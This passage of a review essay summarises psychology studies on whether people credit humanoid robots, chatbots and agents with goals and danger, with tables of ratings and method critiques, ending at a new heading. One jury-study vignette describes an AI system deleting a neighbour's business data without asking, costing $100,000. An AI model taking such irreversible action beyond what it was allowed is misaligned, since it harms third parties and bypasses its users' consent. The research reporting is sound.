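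The separate parts of the scale are more informative. People who found an agent more disturbing were more suspicious of it, and those who found it more lifelike were very slightly more suspicious. People who considered it more rational, intelligent and intentional were less suspicious. This fits the earlier point that attributing goals to a machine need not make it seem threatening. But participants gave these ratings after they heard the offer, so suspicion may have affected the ratings rather than the reverse.

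Some of the suspicion may have been directed at a person rather than the robot. In the earlier studies, a few participants said they suspected someone who might be controlling it. In the parking study, some participants imagined such a person, and the more they suspected the robot and its offer, the more they also suspected the person. Like the guests who met Optimus, they may have seen the machine as a way for somebody else to pursue a goal.

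In the 2025 experiment, a human or robot car salesperson, described as either autonomous or not, offered a discount of about 5% or 85%. Lebrun and colleagues report that participants were more suspicious of both the salesperson and its manager when the salesperson was autonomous, but thought both had ulterior motives even when it was not. Suspicion of a robot is therefore not always evidence that people attribute a goal to the robot itself.

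### On a screen and in the room

Many of these results come from people looking at pictures, but for the second part of their 2024 study, Lebrun and colleagues set up a table at a New Zealand university. There, either the man or NAO offered cookies to passers-by who did not know they were in an experiment. A researcher controlled the robot remotely. The percentages below are for people who accepted the cookie, including some who took it but refused the money.

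| Who made the offer | Cookie alone | Cookie and $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Man, in a picture | 26% | 12% |
| NAO, in a picture | 53% | 40% |
| Man, in person | 65% | 24% |
| NAO, in person | 61% | 30% |

Money made people less likely to accept in all four cases. Online, people were much more willing to take a cookie from the robot than from the man. In person, this difference disappeared, mainly because far more people accepted a cookie from the man. About half of those who saw his picture mentioned not taking food from strangers, but hardly anyone who met him did. Meeting the robot in person did not significantly change how many people accepted its cookie.

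This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of physical presence, though. The online participants were American adults imagining what they would do, while those at the university were mostly students with a real cookie in front of them. People also may not worry about taking food from strangers until a questionnaire makes them think about it.

The first of the two drone experiments is a cleaner test, because everybody did the same task in a laboratory. About half of the 135 participants worked with a life-size humanoid robot in the room, and the others worked with an animated version projected at the same size. When the robot disagreed with them, participants reversed their decision about whether to kill in 61.9% of cases, and its physical presence made no significant difference. But they rated the physical robot as slightly more intelligent (4.09 versus 3.86 on a five-point scale).

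Holbrook and colleagues suggest that both versions were so human-like that a physical body added little. Their second experiment weakens this explanation, because the machine that gave its advice as text was nearly as persuasive as the humanoid. The difficulty of the task may explain the result better. Participants were only about 55% confident in their first answers, so almost any adviser that seemed competent could have swayed them.

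Other effects may also be weaker in person. Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues (2020), in *A Robot by Any Other Frame*, used the opposite design, keeping NAO's body the same and changing its description and behaviour. In an online experiment, people who read a description that emphasised the robot's mind gave it higher scores for mental capacities than those who read a plainer one (2.79 compared with 2.14 on a five-point scale). In another, people who watched videos of NAO playing the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between poles, gave it higher scores if it said "we", waved and looked at its partner than if it looked only at the game (2.39 compared with 1.79). Both effects were fairly large, but 170 of the 232 people who completed the video experiment failed its attention checks, leaving only 62.

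The researchers then combined the two descriptions and the two kinds of behaviour in a live experiment, in which 99 people played the game with NAO. The richer description and the more social behaviour each raised the average score by only 0.19 points, compared with about 0.6 points online, and neither effect was significant.

Wallkötter and colleagues tentatively suggest that a live robot gives people so many cues that no single one matters much. This is plausible, but they did not establish that the effects are smaller in person, because a direct comparison of the live and online results found no statistically significant differences. They estimate that a proper test would need more than 200 participants.

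If they are right, studies that use pictures may also exaggerate the effect of a robot's body. A photograph of Geminoid gives people little to judge except its face. Someone who has watched a humanoid fail three times to open a door has better evidence about what it can do, and may pay less attention to how human it looks.

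## Ratings of chatbots, robots and other real AI systems

Surveys about real products show which machines people credit with goals, but they cannot separate the effect of a machine's body from the effects of its other features, because the products differ in many ways at once. A chatbot talks but has no body, a robot vacuum cleaner has a body but does not talk, and a chess program has no body and does not talk. Experiments can isolate the effect of a body by keeping the machine's behaviour the same.

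Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) made one of the widest comparisons in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*. They asked 975 people in the United States about 14 AI systems and 12 other things, ranging from a rock to an adult human. The sample matched the US population in age, sex and ethnicity. Each participant rated a random 13 of the 26 after seeing a name, a picture and a two-sentence description of each.

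Participants rated how far the entity could "make plans and work towards goals" and how much self-control it had, each on a scale from 0 ("Not at all") to 100 ("A great deal"). The researchers averaged the two ratings to measure agency. They measured experience in the same way, using two questions about pain and pleasure.

### Cicero, Sophia and the ant

Among the AI systems, average agency scores ranged from 21.85 for Jennie, a robot puppy meant to comfort people, to 39.42 for Cicero, a program that Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. The rock averaged 4.01 and the adult human 93.72.

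| System | What the description said it could do | Body | Agency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero | Negotiate, cooperate and deceive to compete with the best players | None | Above ChatGPT; highest of the AI systems |
| AlphaZero | Use advanced strategies to beat the best players at chess, Go and shogi | None | Above ChatGPT |
| AgentGPT | Achieve complex goals by splitting instructions into subtasks | None | Above ChatGPT |
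| Sophia | Hold simple conversations, give speeches, gesture | Humanoid | Above ChatGPT |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving car | Control speed and change lanes under human supervision | Car | Above ChatGPT |
| Replika | Offer companionship in text conversations | Virtual, human-like | No clear difference from ChatGPT |
| Wysa | Offer mental health support in text conversations | Virtual, penguin-like | No clear difference from ChatGPT |
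| Jennie | Respond to touch and sound with lifelike movements | Robot puppy | Lowest of the AI systems |

Cicero and AlphaZero scored at least as high as the humanoid, so people can attribute goals to a program that has no face. Having a body did not guarantee a high score either. Jennie scored lowest despite its lifelike face, and Replika, which has a human-like virtual body, did not score detectably higher than ChatGPT.

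Sophia's rating fits the claim about humanoids better. Participants rated Sophia, which has a human shape, slightly higher in agency than the far more capable ChatGPT. They had read that Sophia could manage simple conversations and that ChatGPT could answer questions on a wide range of topics.

However, a machine can be capable without having goals. An encyclopedia contains a lot of knowledge but doesn't pursue anything, and a chatbot that only answers questions may deserve a modest score for planning. The comparison shows that people gave more agency to the less capable machine, but the survey had no independent measure of how goal-directed either machine was, so it can't show whether they gave more agency to the less goal-directed one.

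The descriptions also make Cicero's score hard to interpret. Participants were unfamiliar with several of the systems, so many were probably rating a sentence about negotiation and deception more than a program they knew. AgentGPT's description contained the phrase "complex goals", which is close to the wording of the first agency question. The safest conclusion is that people attribute goals to faceless software when someone tells them its goal, and a trading program's customers may never read such a description.

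Ants scored clearly higher than every AI system, even Cicero, but this is weak evidence that people rate software too low. Although a program that can outmanoeuvre skilled negotiators seems at least as goal-directed as an ant, the humanoid Sophia also scored below the ant, so any underrating applied to it too. The scale itself is also doubtful, because it puts a human toddler, whose agency rating did not differ significantly from Cicero's, below the ant. Perhaps participants were thinking of toddlers' poor self-control, or perhaps the ant benefited from a description that mentioned building nests, finding food and defending the colony.

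The self-control question may be part of the problem. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans the same four questions about the generative AI they use every day. The two agency questions had a reliability (how consistently they measure the same thing) of 0.60 out of 1, compared with 0.92 for the two experience questions. This implies that answers about planning and self-control correlated at only about 0.43, while those about pain and pleasure correlated at 0.85. Many people apparently think AI is much better at one of the two agency abilities than the other. A score of 39 could therefore come from someone who gives a program 60 for pursuing goals and 18 for controlling itself, and it would understate how goal-directed that person thinks the program is.

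### An earlier survey with humanoids on top

Ladak and colleagues also describe an earlier survey in which Jacobs and colleagues asked people about eight real systems: the voice assistants Alexa and Siri, the vacuum cleaner Roomba, the humanoids Sophia and Atlas, and Beam, Maslo and Sphero. People rated Sophia and Atlas highest in both agency and experience. Taken alone, this result seems to strongly support the claim about humanoids.

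But none of the other six was a program known for strategy. The newer survey also put Sophia above Alexa, Siri and Roomba, so the two surveys' results agree for the systems they share. In the newer survey, programs with no body could be rated as highly as a humanoid if people thought of them as strategists. Beam, which came last for agency in the earlier survey, is a video screen on wheels that lets a distant person look around and talk. If participants saw it as a tool, they may have attributed all the goals to its user.

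The humanoids led the other systems, but Jacobs and colleagues found that people rated all eight as having less agency than a frog. In the 2007 survey by Gray and colleagues, the sociable robot Kismet scored between a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child. This difference shows how much a robot's apparent rank depends on the questions and on what else is in the survey. Because the methods differed, it isn't good evidence that people have become less impressed by robots.

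All of these systems are now old. Meta announced Cicero in 2022, and the description of ChatGPT mentioned conversation but not carrying out tasks. The Claude agents that bargained over a bicycle for Anthropic's staff would have needed a description more like Cicero's. People might therefore rank today's chatbots higher, but these data can't show how much higher.

### Corporations

Participants rated a corporation as having much more agency than any of the 14 AI systems, even though a corporation has no face or body. Its description listed legal powers, such as owning assets and selling stock, but didn't mention plans or strategies, so people didn't need a prompt to think of corporations as pursuing goals.

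Participants who rate a company's ability to plan may be thinking of its managers, who do make plans. They may also be speaking from habit, since news reports often describe what companies want, fear and intend. The first explanation is incomplete, because viewers of Bloom and Veres's films saw purpose in clusters of shapes, which contained no people. If habit matters, people could also learn to attribute goals to software as they hear more about what programs are trying to do.

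Ladak and colleagues similarly suggest that more advanced AI may come to seem more like a corporation. People saw both corporations and AI systems as better at planning than at feeling, though the corporation scored higher on both. The comparison has some support from an experiment they cite by Stuart and Kneer, in which a human, a corporation or a robot chose a fertiliser that polluted groundwater. People gave the robot some of the blame, but less than they gave the human or the corporation for the same decision.

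Ratings of moral responsibility didn't closely follow ratings of agency. The survey also asked how wrong it would be for each entity to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. The Tesla had the highest average on these two questions of any AI system, at 54.58, about the same as a chimpanzee. Cicero, the AI system rated best at planning, came near the bottom and scored significantly higher than only Roomba and AlphaZero. With experience held constant, AI systems rated 10 points higher in agency were, on average, rated less than 3 points higher in moral responsibility.

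The researchers suggest that the Tesla scored highly because a car can kill people. If so, participants were partly rating how much damage each machine could do, which has little to do with its goals. Someone might see Cicero as a cunning negotiator but think its cunning matters only to people playing a board game.

### Language in place of a face

Participants in these surveys saw pictures and descriptions of the chatbots they rated, but not the chatbots' own language, which is their most distinctive cue. Capraro (2026) argues in *LLMorphism* that people treat fluent, responsive language as a sign of a mind because, for most of history, almost only humans produced it. In the 1960s, some users of the program ELIZA thought it understood them, though it worked largely by matching patterns in what they typed. Modern chatbots are much more fluent, so the effect should be stronger.

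There is some evidence that people attribute more agency to a system when they see it use language. In another study by Jacobs and colleagues, people rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after they saw its replies to three short prompts. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a review of research on artificial agents in which people most reliably attributed beliefs, intentions and goals to a system when it used language and responded to people's actions. Many of these people accepted that the system did not really have such states.

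Most research on chatbots has focused more on whether people attribute feelings and consciousness to them than on whether people attribute goals. Colombatto and Fleming reported in 2024 that a majority of a representative US sample attributed at least some conscious experience to ChatGPT (cited in *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). The more often people used ChatGPT, the more conscious experience they attributed to it. Conversation may persuade people that ChatGPT has a mind, or people who already see a mind in it may use it more because they enjoy talking to it. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, since both ChatGPT and the public's experience of it have changed.

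Its result also seems to conflict with later ones. Ladak and colleagues found that people did not rate ChatGPT's capacity for pain and pleasure significantly differently from a rock's. They also cite a national survey in which only 10% of people believed that ChatGPT is sentient. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, 66% of participants gave the AI they use every day a score of zero for both pain and pleasure.

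Much of the conflict probably comes from differences in the questions. Anyone who answers slightly above the bottom of the scale counts as attributing "some degree" of experience, so the average can be very low even when many people do so. Pain and pleasure are also more bodily than consciousness in general. A person could suspect that there is something it is like to be ChatGPT and still be sure that it cannot feel pain.

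How conscious a chatbot seems to people depends on what it says as well as how fluently it says it. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which people saw more consciousness in dialogue that expressed emotion or reflected on the speaker's own thinking. Apparent knowledge had less effect. The same cue also raised some people's ratings and lowered others'. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* gives "I might be wrong" as an example of self-reflection. One reader might take that remark as a sign of an inner life, while another might take it as a stock phrase.

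Language seems to be neither necessary nor sufficient for people to attribute goals to a machine. AlphaZero's description didn't mention language, yet it ranked above the three chatbots on goals. Alexa and Siri, which answer when spoken to, ranked well below AlphaZero. People seem to infer feelings from warm or reflective speech and goals from strategy, so a program's language could make it seem more like a person without making it seem more purposeful.

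### Machine, tool or companion

Descriptions of a chatbot can also change what people attribute to it when its words and behaviour stay the same. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from November 2024 with 470 US adults without expertise in computing. They were randomly assigned to watch no video or one of three videos about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each video lasted less than five minutes, and all three used the same narrator and similar animations.

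The videos followed Dennett's three stances. One presented language models as machines that predict the next word. Another presented them as tools and gave tips for using them. The last presented them as companions and described talking to one as "like talking to a close friend". Participants then rated language models on 40 capacities, using a seven-point scale. The researchers used a statistical technique to group the capacities into cognitive, emotional and physiological ones.

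| Type of capacity | After the companion video | All other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each but left the physiological ones almost unchanged. The machine and tool videos made no detectable difference to any of these ratings, perhaps because most people already thought of language models as machines or tools. The effect of the companion video remained when the researchers left out the five capacities it mentioned, so participants were not just repeating what they had heard, though they may still have been giving the answers that the video seemed to invite. Chen and colleagues found the same effect among 604 new participants in August 2025, using ten of the capacities.

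Half a point is about 9% of the range of a seven-point scale. A proportional shift on the 100-point scale that Ladak and colleagues used would cover half the gap between Cicero and Jennie. The comparison is crude, because the questions differed and a video is longer than two sentences. But it supports the suspicion that Cicero's description raised its score considerably.

An earlier version of the paper, *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, lists the individual items, two of which are directly about goals. The researchers sorted the items into the body, heart and mind categories of Weisman and colleagues. "Working toward a goal" was in the mind group, where ratings averaged 4.68, and it ranked sixth of 13 among people who had seen no video. "Having intentions" was in the body group, where ratings averaged 1.66, but it ranked highest of the 15 items there.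 The later analysis based its categories on the new answers and grouped intentions with the emotional capacities.

People therefore seem fairly comfortable with the idea that a language model works toward a goal, but much less comfortable with the idea that it intends anything, even though both phrases attribute a goal in everyday speech. The difference may be that a goal can come from the user, as when a chatbot works on somebody's tax return, whereas an intention sounds like the chatbot's own. A researcher could conclude that people attribute many goals to chatbots or few, depending on which phrase the survey used.

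Participants who watched the companion video trusted the output of language models less than those who watched the tool video (4.31 compared with 4.77), so attributing more mind to the models did not go with trusting them more. In the follow-up, participants answered factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, some of whose answers contradicted themselves. For example, one answer included both the claim that people could dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and the claim that diving there was banned. The machine video made people less likely to follow such answers, though it had not changed the capacities they attributed to language models.

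### Warmth and competence

Conversations with a working chatbot show the same separation. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 mostly young people each complete 18 interactions with a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.0, on biology, US history, healthy living or relationships. For 58 participants, hidden instructions set the chatbot's warmth and competence to every combination of minimal, medium and maximal levels. For the other 57, the instructions varied two kinds of empathy: working out what the user felt, and appearing to share the feeling.

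Participants rated each version of the chatbot on seven-point scales. The table gives the difference between the minimal and maximal levels.

| Change in the chatbot | Rise in human-likeness | Rise in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 1.31 | 0.60 |
| Competence | No significant effect | 2.31 |
| Working out the user's feelings | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Appearing to share them | 0.49 | No significant effect |

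People rated friendly chatbots as more human, regardless of how competent the chatbots were. They trusted competent chatbots far more but did not see them as more human. Most of the rise in ratings came between the minimal and medium levels, so a very warm chatbot had little advantage over a moderately warm one. According to the paper's summary, personal topics strengthened these effects, but the evidence is weak. Topic explained little of the variation in ratings, and no difference between individual topics remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

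None of the questions were about whether the chatbot had goals. Ratings of human-likeness would be a poor substitute, because the chatbot's competence did not affect them, and a system needs competence to pursue a goal well. Using these ratings to measure goal attribution would lead to the conclusion that a friendly but incompetent chatbot seems more purposeful than a curt but competent one.

In the psychological theory behind the study, a person's warmth partly reflects whether they mean well, and competence reflects whether they can carry out their intentions. A warm chatbot might therefore seem to have kinder goals, but not more of them. This would matter for trust, because the experiment with robot faces suggested that people react strongly to what they think a machine is for.

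### Agents that act more than they talk

Coding agents, trading programs and other systems that act with little conversation would test the claim about faceless software better than chatbots, because conversation makes chatbots seem more like people. No published survey from 2026 appears to have asked people how goal-directed they think such systems are, or compared them with a humanoid robot on that question. The nearest thing to a direct rating is still the one for AgentGPT in the survey by Ladak and colleagues.

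Studies of newer agents have mostly measured something other than whether people attribute goals to them. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people who had worked with a coding agent or a chatbot rated how helpful it was, how much effort it took and which they would prefer to use again. They found the agent more helpful but recognised that they understood less of the work. *Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition–Affect–Conation Framework* (2026), a study of an autonomous agent, measured perceived intelligence, risk and distrust. A user could give a program high ratings on all three and still regard it as a clever but unreliable tool.

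A survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that Americans largely see generative AI as having limited agency and constrained autonomy. However, it gave ChatGPT, Midjourney and DALL-E as examples, and the last two make pictures on request. Limited agency is a reasonable description of an image generator, so the result is weak evidence of what people would think of a program that works unsupervised for a day.

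In an experiment on how mock jurors assign fault, Nguyen and colleagues described an agent that acts on its own. In one of their four stories, a restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix a slow website. The system finds that the server is full, assumes that older order data no longer matter and deletes them without asking. Most of the data belong to a neighbour's electronics shop, which loses $100,000.

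Participants divided the blame among the neighbour, the restaurant owner, the company behind the AI and the AI itself. They gave the AI some of the blame in 37.1% of responses to this story. One participant gave the AI 65% because it "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first". Another gave it 35% but added that it could do only what the company's settings allowed.

Participants assigned the AI some fault about as often (39.6%) in a story where it only reproduced passages of an unpublished novel that a user had uploaded as when it acted on its own. In the other two stories, about a diet plan and a cloned voice, the figures were 9.5% and 15.6%. The researchers had written the stories with high figures so that the company contributed to the harm, which may have mattered more than whether the AI acted on its own. Participants who thought that AI in general has more agency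 were hardly more likely to assign it more fault (a correlation of 0.12, not clearly different from zero).

*A Life of Its Own* (2026) is based on interviews rather than ratings. Its participants had set up AI companions to wake at scheduled times and do something unprompted. One woman had mentioned in passing that she regretted not attending a certain school. After a scheduled wake-up, her companion searched the school's website without being asked. She thought of the schedule as her own work but the choice of activity as the agent's. Participants knew how the mechanism worked because they had configured it, but they still experienced the agents as others with their own perspectives.

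These users had chosen AI companions and talked to them regularly, so they were probably more inclined than most people to see an AI as someone. Still, their accounts suggest that an unrequested action can by itself be a cue to agency, much as self-started movement can make a triangle look alive. A coding agent that edits a file nobody mentioned might have the same effect on its user, or the user might see the edit as a bug.

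## Whether a human shape makes a machine seem more dangerous

The other two parts of the claim are that people fear humanoid robots too much and faceless software too little. Psychologists have measured perceived threat separately from agency, usually by showing people pictures or videos of robots. Their results depend heavily on which kind of harm they asked about.

### Robots that could pass for people

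One explanation for the fear of humanlike robots, separate from the uncanny valley, comes from research on human groups. People want their own group to be distinct, and they often react harshly to impostors, such as a meat eater who claims to be vegetarian. In *Blurring human-machine distinctions*, Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten (2016) proposed that a robot that looks exactly like a person provokes a similar reaction because it blurs the line between humans and machines.

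Ferrari and colleagues compared three kinds of robot. Mechanical robots, such as a snake-like machine and one on wheels, looked nothing like people. Humanoids had a roughly human shape but were obviously machines. Androids copied the human body closely and had no visible mechanical parts. In the first study, 182 Italians each saw photographs of a single robot and rated how much they agreed with four statements about the damage it might do to humans and their identity. In the second study, 51 students rated all three kinds.

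In *I, Robot*, Müller, Gao and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison in three studies with students, who each rated 12 robots. The table gives the average damage ratings on a scale from 1 (complete disagreement) to 7 (complete agreement).

| Study | People | Mechanical | Humanoid | Android |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrari and colleagues, first | 182 | 2.19 | 2.62 | 3.23 |
| Ferrari and colleagues, second | 51 | 2.78 | 3.08 | 4.16 |
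| Müller and colleagues, first | 55 | 2.02 | 2.56 | 4.12 |
| Müller and colleagues, second | 60 | 1.97 | 2.60 | 4.03 |
| Müller and colleagues, third | 67 | 2.11 | 2.60 | 4.57 |

Mechanical robots always scored lowest and androids highest. Humanoids scored 0.3 to 0.6 points above mechanical robots, while androids scored 0.6 to 2.0 points above humanoids. The claim is about robots like Optimus, which nobody would mistake for a person, so the smaller gap is the relevant one. In the first study by Ferrari and colleagues, that gap fell just short of statistical significance. The average for humanoids also never rose above 3.08 on a scale where 4 is neutral, so on the whole participants disagreed that humanoids would do this kind of damage.

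Müller and colleagues also tested why androids scored so high. They asked participants how much each robot blurred the difference between humans and machines, for example by making them wonder what that difference was. In the first study, these ratings averaged 1.89 for mechanical robots, 2.87 for humanoids and 5.76 for androids. They then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between two conditions goes along with a third variable. If blurring explains the damage ratings, the students whose blurring ratings rose most between two kinds of robot should also be the ones whose damage ratings rose most.

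Blurring accounted for most or all of the difference in damage scores. Androids scored 2.10 points higher on damage than mechanical robots, and blurring contributed an estimated 2.11 points. Humanoids scored 0.54 points higher than mechanical robots, of which blurring contributed an estimated 0.48. In their second study, Ferrari and colleagues had found that the kind of robot still made a difference after they allowed for blurring.

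These analyses fit the theory but don't prove it, because nobody varied blurring separately from appearance. Participants also answered both sets of questions about the same photographs, and the questions overlap. Someone who looks at an android and wonders what still separates people from robots is already close to agreeing that the robot lessens the value of human existence, which is one of the four damage statements.

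### What counts as damage

The other three statements were that the robot could damage relations between people, that someone could easily use it for evil, and that it would soon control humans. A robot could fit the first two of the four if its owner enjoyed its company so much that they stopped calling friends. The statement about evil is mainly about the user, and only the one about control attributes anything like a goal to the robot. None of the four mentions jobs, and physical harm comes up only as an example of evil use.

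Ferrari and colleagues acknowledge that the statements cover different fears, but report that the answers correlated highly and that each statement produced a similar pattern. This consistency makes the ranking of the robots more reliable. It could also mean that participants were expressing a general dislike of androids and paid little attention to the particular harm in each statement.

Neither team asked about software. Even the snake-like robot has a body, so the studies can't show whether a faceless program would have scored below a humanoid.

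These studies also do not show that people feared androids because they attributed goals to them. Ferrari and colleagues found that the robots' appearance explained the damage ratings, but their perceived capacity to feel did not. In the third study by Müller and colleagues, students rated the mechanical robots, which had heads and arms, as having more agency than the humanoids (3.44 compared with 2.99) but as less damaging. For each kind of robot, students who saw more agency tended to see more damage, but the correlations ranged only from 0.13 to 0.37, and some were not significant.

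### Jobs, safety and injury

Researchers who study conflict between groups distinguish threats to a group's identity from "realistic" threats to its jobs, resources and safety. Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016) measured both in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*. They showed 311 people in the United States a four-minute documentary-style film that included an interview with either NAO or the android Geminoid. The robots spoke the same words in the same voice.

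In one version of the film, the robot and the narrator said that new robots could outperform people at weightlifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving. In the other, they said only that robots could do these things. In a pilot study, 85 other people had judged the two robots about equally capable, so the experiment changed the body while keeping perceived ability roughly the same. Participants then rated how threatening robots in general were on seven-point scales.

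| What viewers learned | Robot interviewed | Threat to jobs, safety and resources | Threat to human identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots outperform people | Geminoid | 4.88 | 4.56 |
| Robots outperform people | NAO | 4.25 | 3.65 |
| Robots can do the tasks | Geminoid | 4.33 | 3.87 |
| Robots can do the tasks | NAO | 4.49 | 3.74 |

The android made robots seem more threatening only when viewers also learned that robots outperform people. Learning this had no clear effect when the robot was NAO. Yogeeswaran and colleagues suggest that people may see a capable humanoid as a useful machine under human control, but a capable android as a competitor.

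The same combination affected support for robotics research. Among viewers who learned that robots outperform people, support averaged 5.12 out of 10 after the interview with Geminoid and 5.85 after the one with NAO. Among the other viewers, support was slightly higher after the interview with Geminoid, but the difference was not significant.

The experiment included no machine-like robots or software. The researchers wondered whether a machine that looked enough like an appliance would seem harmless even if it outperformed people, but they did not test this. Their scale for realistic threat also combined threats to jobs with threats to safety, although a worker may be certain that a robot will take their job but never hurt them.

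People can also feel that robots threaten human identity without wanting to avoid them. In an experiment in *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), some participants watched a video that made them more likely to believe that robots could have conscious minds. They rated robots as a greater threat to human distinctiveness than other participants did (5.06 versus 4.08), but not as a greater threat to safety or jobs. They also expected to feel more comfortable in a shop or restaurant with robot staff. High scores on the damage scale are therefore weak evidence that people think a robot will hurt them.

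The perceived risk of physical injury needs to be measured with its own questions. *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale* (2025) includes items such as how severely a person might be injured. To test the scale, the researchers had participants watch Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, walk and then drop a screwdriver, and they varied the robot's speed. A human shape does not obviously affect this kind of danger, which depends more on a machine's weight, its speed and what it is holding. Someone thinking only about injury may reasonably be more wary of a factory arm than of a small humanoid.

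### Software that chooses its own goals

A program can seem threatening without a body. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, described a fictional assistant called Corion that does calculations and looks up information. In one version, Corion was autonomous, and when a breeze cooled the room, it turned itself on and abandoned its calculations to read about wind and heat. In another, it was sentient and felt intense pleasure from the breeze. Participants then rated how harmful "robots/AIs" might be, for example to future generations.

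Autonomy raised perceived harm in all three experiments that tested it, which had 254, 741 and 1,451 participants. Sentience raised it in a separate experiment with 256 participants, but not in the two larger ones, which varied both qualities at once. This is probably because people who were told only that Corion was sentient assumed it was also more autonomous, while people in the larger experiments were told how autonomous it was.

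The effects were small. Autonomy raised perceived harm by about half a point on a seven-point scale in the first experiment, and explained only 0.3% of the variation in the largest. Autonomy also didn't increase support for banning advanced AI. Sentience increased support for bans in one experiment, reduced it in another and made no difference in the third. But the worst thing the autonomous version of Corion did was read about the weather instead of doing its sums, so it is striking that the description had any effect on how people saw AI in general.

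The description of autonomy was largely about having and changing goals, so this is some of the best evidence that attributing goals to a program makes AI seem more dangerous. But the question mentioned robots as well as AIs, so some participants may have been thinking of a machine with a body. A survey that Pauketat and colleagues cite has the same problem. In 2023, 48% of US adults agreed that AI is a likely cause of human extinction, but the result doesn't show whether they were imagining a program or a humanlike robot.

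Autonomy has a similar effect when the machine is a robot. *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (2023) describes an experiment in which 176 people in the United States watched videos either of robots that could disregard human commands or of robots that could only obey them. Those who saw the autonomous robots perceived more of a realistic threat. A researcher who compares a humanoid with a program therefore needs to make sure that people think the two are equally autonomous.

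Harmful behaviour can make people see less mind in a robot. Swiderska and Küster (2020), in *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents*, showed 112 people a picture of a humanlike robot next to an elderly man who was about to fall. The robot was attacking him with a club, reaching out to help him or doing nothing. On seven-point scales, participants rated the attack as more intentional than the help (5.89 compared with 4.71), but they rated the attacker as less able to feel than the helper (2.67 compared with 3.39). Their ratings of agency did not differ significantly.

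In an earlier experiment with written stories, 125 people attributed less agency to a robot that attacked the man than to one that failed to support him. One of the agency questions was about understanding right from wrong, so the attacker's lower score doesn't mean people saw it as aimless or safe.

### Pictures of robots and support for AI

If a human shape makes AI seem dangerous, a picture of a humanoid robot might turn people against it. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues tested this in March 2020 with a representative sample of 1,936 US adults (*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, 2021). Everyone read a definition of AI. Some saw no picture, while others saw an Amazon Echo Dot and the Siri logo, two real humanoid robots made for personal use, or menacing AIs from films, including a Terminator.

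The researchers also varied the text. Some participants read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, some read that it could end humanity, some read both claims and some read neither. Participants then rated their support for developing AI, funding it and banning it. The researchers reverse-scored the answers about a ban and averaged all three ratings into a score from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support).

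On average, the pictures made no significant difference (p = 0.25). There was no sign that pictures of humanoids lowered overall support for AI compared with pictures of voice assistants, though the products shown do different things. The effect of a picture depended on the text beside it (p = 0.01). Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw the voice assistants with the hopeful text, and lowest (2.22) among those who saw the film AIs with the warning.

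That gap of 0.48 points overstates the effect of the pictures. The two groups had also read opposite messages, and the text alone made a difference of 0.18. Some of the gap is due to chance, because these are the highest and lowest of 16 groups. With about 120 people in each group and answers as varied as these, the highest and lowest averages would typically differ by about 0.3 even if neither pictures nor text had any effect.

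Support is also an imperfect measure of perceived danger, because someone might favour public funding for AI research precisely because they think AI is very dangerous. An American adult who has seen *The Terminator* may also learn little from another picture of it. Still, the experiment suggests that a brief look at a humanoid is not enough to change people's opinions of AI in general.

### When human-likeness reassures

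Human-like features can also reassure people, as they seemed to for drivers of the talking car Iris. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) reviews similar evidence about chatbots. In one study it cites, people who saw a language model as more human also thought its information was more accurate, and in turn saw less risk in the consequences of misinformation.

In their own experiment, 1,256 people asked a chatbot how to invest their savings. The chatbot had a photograph of a person or a picture of a computer, the name David or a bot number, and a friendly or a machine-like style. Participants rated on seven-point scales how human the chatbot seemed, how much they trusted it and how risky it would be to follow its recommendation.

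Reani and colleagues conclude that human-likeness indirectly lowers perceived risk by raising trust. Their figures support this for one kind of trust, cognitive trust, which is trust in the chatbot's competence and reliability. Each extra point of human-likeness that people saw in the chatbot went with 0.218 points more cognitive trust, and each extra point of cognitive trust went with 0.320 points less perceived risk. Multiplying the two gives a 0.070-point reduction in perceived risk for each point of human-likeness.

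But among people with equal cognitive trust, each extra point of human-likeness went with 0.154 points more perceived risk. Subtracting the 0.070-point reduction through trust leaves a total increase of 0.084, so people who found the chatbot more human saw slightly more risk in its advice overall. The researchers also measured trust in the chatbot's warmth and goodwill, which did not lower perceived risk and in some analyses went with slightly more of it.

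The experiment is also weaker evidence about design than its size suggests. The friendly style made the chatbot seem only 0.29 points more human, the photograph added 0.20 and the name added nothing. Trust did not differ significantly between the eight versions. The link between human-likeness and trust therefore comes from differences between people, and someone who tends to trust chatbots may also tend to see them as human without either rating causing the other.

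Participants who rated themselves as knowledgeable about finance gained less trust from human-likeness and saw more risk in a chatbot that seemed human. Perhaps a friendly manner reminded them of a salesperson. Reani and colleagues also cite a study of gambling machines in which human eyes had a similarly mixed effect, raising perceived risk for people who felt powerless and lowering it for people who felt powerful.

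### Why the results differ

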